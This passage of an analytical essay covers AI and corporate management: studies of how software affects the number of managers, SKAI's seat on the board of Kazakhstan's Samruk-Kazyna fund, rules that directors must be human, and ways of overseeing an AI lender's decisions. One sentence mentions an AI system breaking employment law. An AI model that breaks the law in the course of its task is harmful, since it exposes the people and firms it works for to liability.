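In Garicano's formula, a manager needs h(1 − z) of time for each subordinate. The models that include questions or checking make different predictions about how that time changes as AI improves.

| Model | Manager's time needed per subordinate |
|---|---|
| Garicano, if AI only makes questions cheaper or rarer | Falls, with no lower limit |
| Ide and Talamàs, with AI that can do routine work | Rises for managers who had the best workers and now supervise weaker AI agents, falls for others |
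| Xu and colleagues | May rise first because of checking or less skilled staff, then falls |
| Farach | Falls, then levels off above zero |

A company could measure this by recording how many questions each person sends to a manager, how long each answer takes, and how long the manager spends checking AI output. Suppose the manager has 24 hours a week for her reports and each one needs three. If that time falls to half an hour each and stays there for years while the AI keeps improving, she has probably reached a floor like Farach's, and her span can't usefully exceed 48. If it rises to four hours because she is correcting AI output, Xu and colleagues are closer to the truth for her team.

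Her timesheet isn't enough, though, because if her company doubles her team, the time she spends on each person will halve whether or not they need less of it. Similarly, a wider span is weak evidence, because any executive can widen one by cutting managers. The company would also have to track unanswered questions and errors that reach customers. Ideally, it would give the AI to some teams and not others, and keep each team's size unchanged for a while. Block can't make that comparison, because it changed the tools and the number of managers at about the same time.

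## What has happened to managers in firms that adopted new technology

Comparing many companies over several years gives a better idea of what new technology does to management than Block's experience alone. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026) followed 3,017 American public companies from 2010 to 2019 to see whether those that adopted software for coordinating work came to have fewer managers per employee. The software showed people what their colleagues were doing but, unlike today's AI agents, didn't answer questions or make decisions.

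### Task trackers and the share of managers

The study covers three products, Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen, which Gulati and colleagues liken to "Google Docs + dashboards". They let everyone on a team see who is doing what and when it is due. At the accounting-and-payroll firm, a consultant waiting for a colleague to import a customer's records could look up the import date and rearrange her week without asking their manager. Chat programs such as Slack offer only some of these features, and when the researchers tested chat and file-sharing tools separately, they found no clear effect on managers. This is weak evidence against Block's view that hierarchy exists to route information, because chat routes information very well.

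Companies don't publish which software they use or how many managers they have, so the researchers inferred both from public information. They counted a company as an adopter from the first year in which one of its job advertisements listed one of the tools as a required skill. By that measure, 106 companies used the tools in 2010 and 1,251 in 2019. For managers, they used online profiles and résumés that the data firm Revelio Labs had sorted into four levels of seniority. They counted people in the top two levels as managers and divided that number by the total staff in the company's accounts.

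This count leaves out first-line supervisors, yet managers make up 25% of staff in the average company. The top two levels probably include some senior specialists who manage nobody, such as research scientists. The count also doesn't measure layers of management. In a company of ten people with five managers, the chief executive could manage the other four directly, or all five could form a chain.

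The researchers then compared how the share of managers changed at adopters and at companies that never adopted, matching them by industry, size, profitability, age and number of business lines. For example, if the share fell from 26% to 24% at adopters and from 26% to 25% at the others, the estimated effect would be a drop of one percentage point. The matched sample had 622 adopters and 941 non-adopters, and the comparison covered up to four years before and after adoption.

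The share of managers at adopting firms fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to non-adopters, or 3.2% of the average share. At a company with 10,000 employees, that would mean going from about 2,520 managers to 2,440. By comparison, raising the number of direct reports per manager from 8 to 16 removes more than half of a company's managers. Adoption had a larger effect in services (1.3 points) than in manufacturing (0.5 points).

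After adopting new technology, firms employed about 4% more managers than similar companies, but about 20% more of everyone else. Managers' share of staff fell mostly because adopters hired other staff faster, though managers also left at a higher rate. Block, by contrast, cut 40% of its staff at once.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers took total staff numbers from the online profiles instead of the accounts, the drop shrank to 0.2 points and was only borderline significant. When they used adoption by a company's peers to predict its own adoption, to get closer to cause and effect, the drop was 6.2 points. That is more than seven times the main estimate, which suggests that the method also picked up other changes the peers had in common. But adopting Tableau, a program for making charts, had no effect on managers, so the main result probably isn't just a sign that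 companies that buy new software also flatten. Task trackers probably reduce the share of managers a little, but companies chose when to adopt them, and Gulati and colleagues say they can't be confident that the tools caused the change.

### Tools for bosses and tools for peers

A company can need fewer managers for two quite different reasons. A vertical tool, such as software that records what employees do on their computers, lets each manager supervise more people. A lateral tool, such as a shared task board, lets colleagues sort things out among themselves so that they need less supervision. Gulati and colleagues call these type I and type II technologies. In both cases,

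managers needed = supervision that staff need / supervision that one manager can give

Suppose 240 people each need three hours of supervision a week, and a manager has 24 hours a week to give.

| | No tool | Vertical tool | Lateral tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of supervision each person needs | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hours of supervision one manager can give | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| Managers needed | 30 | 20 | 20 |
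| Total hours of supervision | 720 | 720 | 480 |

With the vertical tool, the manager still works 24 hours, but the software monitors people for her, so she can do work that used to take 36 hours. Both tools remove ten managers, so the two organisation charts would look the same. But people decide more for themselves with the lateral tool, while with the vertical tool they are supervised as much as before, by fewer managers who each have more power. Uber's software is an extreme vertical tool, which is why its drivers have almost no managers and very little say.

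So a falling share of managers doesn't show whether decisions have moved down the company. To find out, the researchers counted phrases about working alone, such as "take initiative" and "minimal supervision", and skills for working with colleagues, such as teamwork and negotiation, in advertisements for non-managerial jobs. After adoption, the first group rose by 5.2% and the second by 7.2%.

These changes are small in absolute terms. The average advertisement contained about two of the phrases about working alone, and adopters added one more for every nine advertisements. They also added one more skill for working with colleagues for every 33 advertisements. Both increases remained when the researchers excluded IT jobs and advertisements that mentioned the tools, but shrank when they accounted for other changes, such as the adoption of cloud computing. Advertisements also describe the person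 a company hopes to hire, and a manager may still approve everything that person does. The evidence for fewer managers is therefore stronger than the evidence that employees gained decision rights.

The researchers tested only lateral tools, and they leave open whether AI will be one. AI could help a few managers control more people, or help colleagues coordinate without a manager. It could also create so much extra work for managers that companies need more of them, at least at first, much as in Xu and colleagues' model of checking AI output.

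Block's company world model could be both kinds of tool. An engineer might use it laterally, to find out what another team is doing, while Jack Dorsey might use it vertically, to check whether any team in the company is behind. Which use matters more depends on who may ask what and who can act on the answers. Researchers could check whether engineers at Block may now start or stop projects that once needed a manager's approval, and whether Dorsey overrules them more or less often than the managers did.

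### Companies that hired AI specialists

Companies used AI before there were AI agents, mostly to make predictions from data. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied how the staff of American public companies changed between 2010 and 2018 as the companies invested in AI. They left out technology companies because they wanted to study companies that use AI rather than make it. They measured investment by the share of employees whose jobs, patents or publications mentioned any of 67 terms closely tied to AI, such as "recurrent neural network".

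Companies that hired more AI specialists became flatter. If a company's share of specialists grew by one standard deviation more, which is a sizeable difference between companies, its share of employees who managed nobody rose by about 1.6 percentage points. The share of team leads and middle managers fell by 0.8 points, and that of senior leaders by about 0.7. In a company of 10,000 people, that would be about 80 fewer team leads and middle managers. A company's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it would invest in AI, so it's unlikely that companies that were already flat simply invested more.

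The same companies also shifted toward better-educated staff. The share of staff without a college education fell by about 7 percentage points, and job advertisements asked for about half a year more schooling. In Garicano's model, workers who know more bring fewer questions to their managers. Hiring graduates could therefore have flattened the hierarchy, even if no AI system answered employees' questions.

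The economist John Van Reenen (2022) raised another difficulty when he discussed a draft of the paper at a conference. Growing companies may both invest in AI and hire mostly junior staff. Suppose a company has 70 employees who manage nobody and 30 managers. If it grows by 20 people, 18 of them junior, its junior share rises from 70% to 73% even if AI has no effect. Babina and colleagues found that companies investing in AI did grow faster, and their controls for size and finances in 2010 don't account for growth over the following eight years. The task-tracker study has a milder version of this problem. Its adopters also grew quickly, but its main estimate accounts for each company's size every year.

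Van Reenen also pointed out that companies get much of their AI inside software they buy. A retailer that buys a forecasting module from SAP, the business software company, may not need any AI specialists. It would count as a company with no AI, although it might use more AI than a rival with a dozen specialists. This matters more now that companies can subscribe to AI agents without hiring anyone.

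Van Reenen also noted that AI specialists seemed to be a trivially small share of staff. They were too few to have raised the junior share by 1.6 points just by being junior themselves. It also seems unlikely that they reorganised whole companies. Their arrival may instead be a sign that a company was changing in many ways at once.

### Flattening before AI

Large American companies were removing layers of management long before these tools existed. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied reporting lines at more than 300 of them from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than a quarter, and the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven.

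Competition was one cause of flatter hierarchies. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) used a change in trade rules to isolate its effect. When trade became freer, companies removed positions between the chief executive and the division managers, and had more people report to the chief executive. These changes did not require new technology, although companies under pressure from imports may also have bought some.

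Rajan and Wulf took the change as a sign that chief executives were delegating more. Wulf later came to doubt this. In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), she drew on interviews with executives and records of how they spent their time, and concluded that flattened companies can have more control and decision-making at the top. For example, if a company has three group executives who each supervise two division heads, and the chief executive removes the group executives, she has six direct reports instead of three. The company is flatter, and she can interfere directly in more decisions, such as a division's pricing or hiring. Dorsey, who regrets having delegated too much, may want something similar.

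Technology hasn't always made companies flatter. According to Gulati and colleagues, Guadalupe and Wulf found that companies which invested more in communication technology had more levels of management. A 2014 study by Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Van Reenen and Raffaella Sadun found that workers had less autonomy where companies used intranets, but more where software gave them direct access to information. People ask their boss more often when asking is easier, but they don't need to when they can find the answer themselves. An AI assistant seems to belong with the second kind of software, unless the company sets it up to refer decisions upwards.

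Task trackers may explain only a small part of the general decline in the share of managers from 2010 to 2019. The average share at the 3,017 companies fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, or about 2.8 points over the nine years. Task trackers reduced the share by about 0.8 points at companies that adopted them, and about 41% of companies had done so by 2019. That works out to about 0.3 points for the average company, roughly an eighth of the decline. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different samples, but other causes would still account for most of the decline even if the tools had their full estimated effect.

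### Amazon and Meta

The largest technology companies also began cutting managers before AI agents could have replaced many of them. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the company's main divisions to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He said the company had added many managers as it grew, and that they held too many meetings and slowed decisions.

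If a division had 800 individual contributors and 100 managers, it had to raise its ratio of contributors to managers from 8 to 9.2. It could do that by removing 13 managers, or by retitling 12 managers as individual contributors, which gives 812 to 88 without losing anybody. A retitled manager with a team of two might keep doing much of the same work, but a study that counts managers from online profiles would still record the change as flattening.

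Amazon then announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, explained the October cuts to staff by writing that AI was transforming business and that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture, and that neither money nor AI was the main reason, at least for the moment. They can both be right if Amazon was removing layers it already thought unnecessary and AI made the decision more urgent. But Galetti did not claim that AI was already doing the managers' work.

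Meta also began early. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg removed several layers of management and asked many managers to become individual contributors, but said he generally did not want anyone to have more than ten direct reports. By 2026 Meta was planning an AI-focused engineering group with up to 50 people per manager. A manager with 50 reports and 24 hours a week for them could give each less than half an hour. That may work for experienced engineers who chose the team. It would be harder in a customer support department where many people are in their first job, so the ratio is poor evidence of what the rest of Meta could do.

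Other technology companies made similar plans. Fortune (2025) reported that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, intended to cut 500 of the company's 4,100 roles in what he called a "crazy, efficient revolution". Palantir sells AI software, so like Block it gains from appearing to need fewer people because of AI. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a chief executive whose layoffs of "measurers" included middle managers, but also quoted an executive who expected AI to make management layers more efficient, not remove them.

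Korn Ferry, a consultancy, reported in 2025 that 41% of the employees it surveyed said their company had cut layers of management, and that many felt directionless without them. Korn Ferry recruits executives and sells advice on leadership and organisation, so it has an interest in showing that companies miss their managers. The 41% is also a share of employees, and the share of companies would be lower if large companies were more likely to have cut layers. Still, the employees' complaint fits Google's experience without managers.

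### AI, cost cutting and fashion

Four explanations for the recent cuts are plausible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI does part of managers' work | Cuts follow adoption of AI, and remaining managers spend less time on each report |
| Executives expect AI to do it soon | Cuts come before the tools work, and some companies rehire |
| Companies want to save money | Cuts are largest where profits or growth have disappointed, whatever tools the company uses |
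| Executives copy one another | Cuts spread among companies that watch each other, with similar ratios and similar language |

The timing counts against the first explanation for the early cuts. Dorsey says coding tools became able to handle Block's software in December 2025, fifteen months after Amazon set its ratio and more than two years after Meta began removing layers. Block fits the second explanation better, since it cut staff before its company world model was ready. Ordinary cost cutting probably accounts for much of the rest, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then grew more slowly. Copying is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because companies in the same industry also face the same markets and buy the same tools.

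AI therefore probably explains little of the flattening before 2025. It has likely contributed more since then, but executives may so far have cut more managers because of what they expect AI to do than because of the work it already does. That could change quickly, since the agents available in late 2026 can do far more of a manager's reporting and scheduling than a task board from 2019 could.

It's also unclear whether flatter companies do better. Gulati and colleagues did not test whether adopters performed better with fewer managers. In *Corporate Hierarchy* (2025), Ewens and Giroud used the résumés of 7 million employees to estimate the layers of hierarchy in more than 3,100 American public companies, and found ten on average. Companies with more layers had higher administrative costs but also better operating performance. They also promoted more people from within and kept employees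 for longer. Successful companies may be able to afford more managers, so this doesn't show that adding a layer raises profits, but it also gives executives no reason to assume that removing one will.

Researchers could measure the effect of AI agents by again comparing adopters with non-adopters, but they would need to measure adoption by how much staff use agents, for example from suppliers' billing records, because job advertisements would miss agents that a company buys. They would also need payroll or personnel records that show who sets whose pay and approves whose work, to tell whether a manager whom Amazon had retitled as an individual contributor was still managing.

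## AI on the board, and the company law that requires people

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a state holding company whose investments include the national telecoms operator, the power grid and a large uranium producer. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The board sits above the chief executive, and company law gives it the final say on most core decisions.

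### What SKAI votes on

The sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna has $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). SKAI, the AI system on its board, can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters (Marabai, 2025, *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, Euronews). The board's powers include pricing new shares, setting the terms of large bond issues, and buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). In 2025 the board approved the fund's plan for 2026 to 2030 and its budget for 2026.

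The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so SKAI's vote would have settled any 3–3 split. A seventh person joined on 20 December but attended none of the three meetings left that year. If all seven people vote, SKAI can't carry a proposal but can block one they back by 4 to 3. Its opposing vote would make a 4–4 tie, and the proposal would fail unless the chairman has a casting vote. Close votes are probably rare, because the prime minister chairs the board and the government is the only shareholder.

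SKAI's first meeting was on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that the fund would comfortably exceed its procurement plan. An analyst could have done this work with a spreadsheet. SKAI attended six of the seven meetings between its election and the end of the year, and the one it missed may have taken place before it was switched on. It did not sit on the audit committee or the committee that advises on executives' pay. The attendance table doesn't show how anyone voted, so outsiders can't tell from it whether SKAI has ever disagreed with the other board members.

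The fund has since described SKAI more modestly. According to Ospanov, its notice to the stock exchange called SKAI an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page of its sustainability report, lists SKAI as an ordinary member and counts four independent directors, all of them people. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a platform "used in the work of the Board". The fund's report on compliance with its governance code mentions only a system based on AI technologies. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), from the stock exchange KASE, includes SKAI in a board of "eight people".

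### Whether the appointment is lawful

Under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only an individual may be a director, and a director may not transfer the job to anyone else. A special law governs the fund, but Ospanov points out that it sets no separate rule on who may sit on the board, so the general rule should apply. When an association of minority shareholders complained, the fund replied that the special law lets its sole shareholder elect the members, which doesn't settle who is eligible. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the fund's sustainability report, where the fund states that it selects directors under the joint-stock company law.

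In 2025, 16 of the board's 21 meetings were absentee votes, in which directors return ballots instead of meeting. Ospanov asks who signs SKAI's ballot in these votes. If a staff member uploads the papers, runs the system and signs, a court could treat that person as acting as a director without having been elected.

The risk of a lawsuit still looks small. Under the article Ospanov discusses, only a shareholder, or a director who voted against a decision or missed the vote, can challenge it, and the sole shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. If a court ignored SKAI's vote, a decision backed by a majority of the human directors would probably survive. Ospanov nevertheless advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

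SKAI was still on Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page in August 2026. On 1 December President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's ineffective boards and gave the government a month to prepare a reform. The government also replaced the chief executive who had called SKAI "a quantum leap". The reform could easily change SKAI's position.

### Earlier appointments

Companies had announced AI directors and chief executives before, but none of those systems had a vote that the law recognised.

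| System | Company and year | Title | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong, 2014 | Board member, later described as an observer | Screened investments, with an informal veto |
| Tang Yu | NetDragon, China, 2022 | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | Supported human executives' decisions |
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Board observer | Analysed discussions as they happened |
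| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan, 2025 | Board member | Analyses papers and has a vote of doubtful validity |

VITAL had the lowest legal status and possibly the most influence. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a life sciences venture capital firm, announced that the software would vote on investments like any other director. Hong Kong law did not treat it as a director, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said it had observer status. But the partners had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL approved. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that gave it some real authority but no formal authority.

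Tang Yu's title was mostly publicity. PYMNTS reports that people still made the major decisions at NetDragon, as they did at the drinks company Dictador, which had named a humanoid robot, Mika, its experimental chief executive. Aiden Insight has the most accurate title of the four, because it follows the board's live discussion, supplies data and suggests options, while the directors make the decisions.

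### The natural-person rule

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, so a Delaware company can't elect an AI system as a director. It probably can't get around the rule by rewriting its charter either. Section 141(a) puts the business under the management or direction of the board, and although it allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to others, it refers to them as a "person or persons".

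British law is a little looser. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so another company can fill a second seat. Parliament passed a ban on this in 2015, with exceptions, but governments then delayed bringing it into force. An AI system can't fill either seat, because it is neither a human being nor a company. Under British law, a shadow director is a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. If a board routinely did whatever a supplier's software recommended, a claimant might argue that the supplier was a shadow director, although the supplier would answer that it had given no instructions.

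In a German stock corporation, only a natural person with full legal capacity may sit on the management board or on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The management board must run the company on its own responsibility, and supervisory board members may not have others do their work.

The natural-person rule determines who may hold a board seat. It doesn't stop human directors from approving everything an AI system proposes, though other duties limit how far they can do this.

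### Delegation, advice and monitoring

Directors of a large company have to delegate because no board can run one itself. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can't contract away their basic duties, but that an informed decision to delegate is an ordinary exercise of business judgement. Two years later, in *Quickturn v. Shapiro*, it struck down a takeover defence that would have stopped a newly elected board from using one of its powers for six months. A contract that bound a board to follow an AI system's budgets for five years would face the same objection. British directors may delegate too, but they must still supervise the people they delegate to, as the court held in a case about the collapse of Barings, a bank destroyed by one trader's hidden losses.

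A board can safely use an AI system that advises it, or one that proposes decisions for approval if the directors consider the proposals. It can also let a system act subject to a veto if the board sets limits, watches the results and can end the arrangement. Letting a system allocate all the company's money on its own, with no one able to stop it, would almost certainly exceed what a board can lawfully delegate.

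Directors can also rely on other people's work. Section 141(e) of the Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports by officers and employees, or other people with expert competence whom the company chose with care. An AI system is not a person, so it probably doesn't count as an expert. But directors can rely on a forecast that the finance chief prepared with AI, checked and presented to the board. The AI's supplier is a legal person and could in theory be the expert, but a supplier that sells access to a general model hasn't given an opinion on one customer's budget, and its contract will usually disclaim any.

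Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a stricter test in its 2011 ISION ruling on legal advice. Directors must give a qualified, independent adviser the full facts and then check for themselves that the advice is plausible. Directors who never opened the AI system's report would fail the plausibility requirement.

*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes two judgments from 2026 in which Australian courts considered directors' use of AI. In *ASIC v Bekier*, which concerned the directors of the casino group Star Entertainment, the Federal Court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through their board papers. It objected to them doing so privately, without an agreed policy, and added that technology can't replace judgement. In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, two directors asked ChatGPT instead of a lawyer how to remove a third, and it cited a clause that was not in the company's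 constitution. The judge found that they had treated the third director oppressively, and remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". Neely concedes that neither judgment makes a board liable for using a summary tool.

Boards commonly use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often with no formal policy, according to Birchall (2026) in *Bots in the boardroom*. Courts may come to expect directors to use AI in some of these ways. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that when AI lets directors analyse more, stakeholders may expect more from reasonable diligence. A director might then have to explain why she didn't use AI to test management's figures.

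Directors must also monitor what they have delegated. Delaware's rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), and the state's Supreme Court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Claimants seldom win, because they have to prove bad faith. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no process of its own for hearing about food safety.

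The duty covers breaches of the law much more than bad business decisions. In 2009 a Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages. A board whose AI system chose poor products would therefore face little risk of liability under *Caremark*. But if the system broke employment law, as Luna did at Andon Market, the board would need to show that it had a way to learn of such problems. Delaware's Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in a 2023 case about McDonald's, so an executive in charge of the system has to monitor it as well.

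### A budget that nobody read

Suppose the accounting-and-payroll firm is a Delaware company with five directors. Its AI system recommends giving accounting $8 million and payroll $2 million. The directors approve the split without opening the system's report. Payroll falls behind its rivals, and a later review finds that an even split would have earned $3 million more.

The bad result alone doesn't make anyone liable. Under the business judgement rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. If they had read the report, asked why payroll got so little and then approved the same split, the claim against them would fail.

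A shareholder suing on the company's behalf would therefore challenge how the directors decided. The closest precedent is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors agreed to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Approving a budget without reading it is arguably worse, although splitting $10 million is a much smaller decision than selling the company.

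The directors would probably still pay nothing. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one. The clause doesn't cover bad faith, but the shareholder would have to show that the directors knew they had a duty to consider the budget and deliberately ignored it. One unread report is weak evidence of that. If the minutes showed that they approved forty of the system's proposals in a row without a question, the claim would be much stronger. The shareholder would still need evidence about whether anyone had checked the proposals, because a low override rate alone doesn't show that.

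The finance chief who installed the system is more exposed to liability. Since 2022 a charter clause can protect officers too, but not against claims that belong to the company, as this one does. If she had never tested the system's forecasts, she might be the only person who had to pay. The supplier would owe whatever its contract provided, often no more than the fees the firm had paid.

The same facts would play out differently elsewhere.

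| Place | What makes the directors liable | How they might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Gross negligence, or bad faith if the charter protects them | The charter clause |
| Britain | Failing to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and causing a loss | Shareholders may forgive negligence afterwards, but the company can't excuse it in advance |
| Germany (stock corporation) | A loss that their conduct may have caused, unless they prove that they took proper care | Shareholders can waive the claim, in general only after three years |

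South African directors face a similar risk. A legal consultancy there warns that directors who adopt an AI model's output as their own decision may lose the protection of the business judgement rule (Davison, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*).

In all these places, directors get far more legal protection from reading and questioning the report than from making the right decision. That gives boards a reason to keep good minutes, but directors could satisfy a Delaware court by asking questions about the system's summary for an hour, without ever investigating the options it left out.

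### Software as a director, and companies without people

Some scholars think the law should let AI direct companies, or that it already does. The mildest proposal gives an AI system a seat among human directors. According to Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) argues that AI could take on a human-like role in corporate governance. An AI system has no friendship with the chief executive or fees to protect, as human independent directors often do. Samruk-Kazyna similarly claims that SKAI reduces "the influence of the human factor".

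But a system can't be more independent than the people who run it. SKAI works from documents that the fund's staff upload, and it runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies the fund invests in. A human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom in this way would have to declare an interest whenever the board discussed the company. An outside supplier would solve this problem, but Park found that training choices could affect how a model ranks stakeholders, and the supplier would bring its own.

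Shawn Bayern went much further in 2014, when he argued that American law already allowed a company run by software with no people in it. He proposed using a limited liability company, which has members instead of shareholders and doesn't need a board. Someone forms the company, signs an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever a given program decides, transfers money to it, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property, make contracts and be sued. Bayern saw this as a way to let autonomous software take part in ordinary business without new legislation.

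The weak point is her resignation. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that legislators had never meant to allow companies without members and that courts were unlikely to read the statutes that way. Scherer's argument seems stronger, since judges seldom infer a large change in the law from a default rule about dissolution. A promoter could try to avoid the problem by having two companies own each other, so that each always has a member, but a court that disliked the first scheme would probably dislike this one too.

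Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), agreed with Bayern that such companies were possible but considered them dangerous, because prison and disgrace don't deter a program as they do human criminals, and a program can copy itself into a new company when the authorities close the old one. LoPucki also doubted that governments would stop them. States and countries compete for company registrations and mostly recognise one another's companies, so a company registered in one lenient place could operate in most others.

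Criminals can already hide behind shell companies with hired directors, so letting software direct a company adds less danger than it first appears to. It does make the owner harder to find, because investigators can arrest and question a hired director, who may name the owner, but would have nobody to arrest if software directed the company and its founder had covered her tracks.

In 2021 Wyoming let companies built on blockchain programs register as "algorithmically managed", though they still had members, and people had to be able to update the programs. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 instead barred legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would also prohibit an AI system from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Company law in most places already requires directors to be people, so the bill would change little for boards, but it would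 rule out an AI chief executive like the one Skyfall AI wants to install.

Banking rules are an obstacle too. An American bank that opens an account for a company generally has to identify an individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company without people could not name one, so it would have to hold its money in cryptocurrency or find someone willing to be named.

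## How a company with AI at its centre could be held accountable

A board can read and question a yearly budget, but not each of the thousands of small decisions a day that a company like the one Block describes would run on. Suppose a flat payments company has an AI system that makes 10,000 loans a day to merchants, averaging $800 each. On a typical day, a careful lender would have refused 200 of them, and the company loses an average of $400 on each of those. Somebody should be able to explain and correct any of these loans, and should bear the consequences.

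### Reviewing 10,000 loans a day

If a person spent five minutes on each loan, reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, a day's work for 104 people. That is expensive but possible. Review pays for itself when

chance that a loan is bad × chance that the reviewer notices × loss on a bad loan > cost of one review

At $48 an hour, a five-minute review costs $4. If 2% of loans are bad, each bad loan loses $400 and the reviewer catches half of them, a review saves an average of $4, so the company would just break even.

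Reviewers would find it hard to notice half of the bad loans. Each would see 96 loans a day, of which about two were bad, and would mostly look at data the system had already used. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests for approval start approving them by habit. Reviewers would also turn down some good loans. If they rejected 3% of the 9,800 good ones, 294 merchants a day would be refused a loan they should have received.

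The company could instead check a random 1%, or 100 loans, which one person can review in about eight hours. But that sample would include only about two of the 200 bad loans, and on 13% of days it would include none.

The sample works better as an alarm. Suppose the company stops lending whenever a day's sample contains six or more bad loans. At the usual rate of 2%, that would happen by chance about once in two months. If a fault raised the rate to 10%, the alarm would go off on the first day 94% of the time. If the rate only doubled to 4%, the alarm would have a 21% chance of going off each day, and the company would need about a week of samples to be fairly sure of catching the fault. The company can therefore use samples to detect that the whole system has got worse, but they do almost nothing to help a merchant whose own loan was a mistake.

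### The case against sign-off

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, thinks companies involve people in decisions far too often. In an excerpt from his book *No One Works Here*, published in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026), he argues that companies that insist on a human "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday" are the most likely to fall behind, though he accepts that some decisions still need a person.

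The loan example partly supports him. If full review delayed every loan by a day and 5% of the good customers borrowed elsewhere, the company would lose 490 loans a day. At a fee of $80 each, that is about $39,000, nearly as much as the reviewers' wages. The hiring study described earlier is another reason to doubt that reviewers would improve on the software.

But competition can push companies to drop worthwhile checks. A merchant who can't repay a loan may lose her shop, and that loss doesn't appear in the lender's accounts. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents that compete on price and speed to skip expensive safety checks, so they propose mandatory minimum checks for some kinds of task, including financial transactions. Cheek's argument is strongest against approving decisions one at a time, and a company can stop doing that and keep other controls.

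### What other controls catch

The figures below are invented, but they are consistent with one another and with the 10,000 loans.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $10 million on a day's lending | A fault that multiplies lending | Bad loans within the cap | Almost none |
| Loan officer approves loans above $2,500 | Up to 6 bad loans, all of them large | Small bad loans | 100 hours |
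| Checker that uses a different model | About 120 bad loans | Mistakes both models make | 35 hours |
| One-day delay before paying out | Faults that staff notice within a day | Loans that go wrong later | Little, but merchants wait |
| Appeal to a person | Wrong refusals and unfair terms | Loans that are too generous | 50 hours |
| Log of reasons | Nothing by itself, but staff can trace a mistake | Reasons the system gives falsely | Little |
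| Named owner | Nothing by itself, but someone must act on findings | Whatever nobody reports to the owner | One person's job |
| Quarterly report to the board | Slow trends and badly chosen objectives | Any single loan | A few days a quarter |

The independent checker gives the best results for the amount of human review it needs. It misses 40% of the bad loans and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones, so people review 414 loans, of which 120 are bad. That is sixty times as many bad loans as the random sample finds, for about four times the work. A checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks, like Seymour Cash at Anthropic's snack shop, might find only 40 of the bad loans. Even models from different suppliers will make the same mistake if both rely on the same false sales record, so the checker should also have information that the lender lacks.

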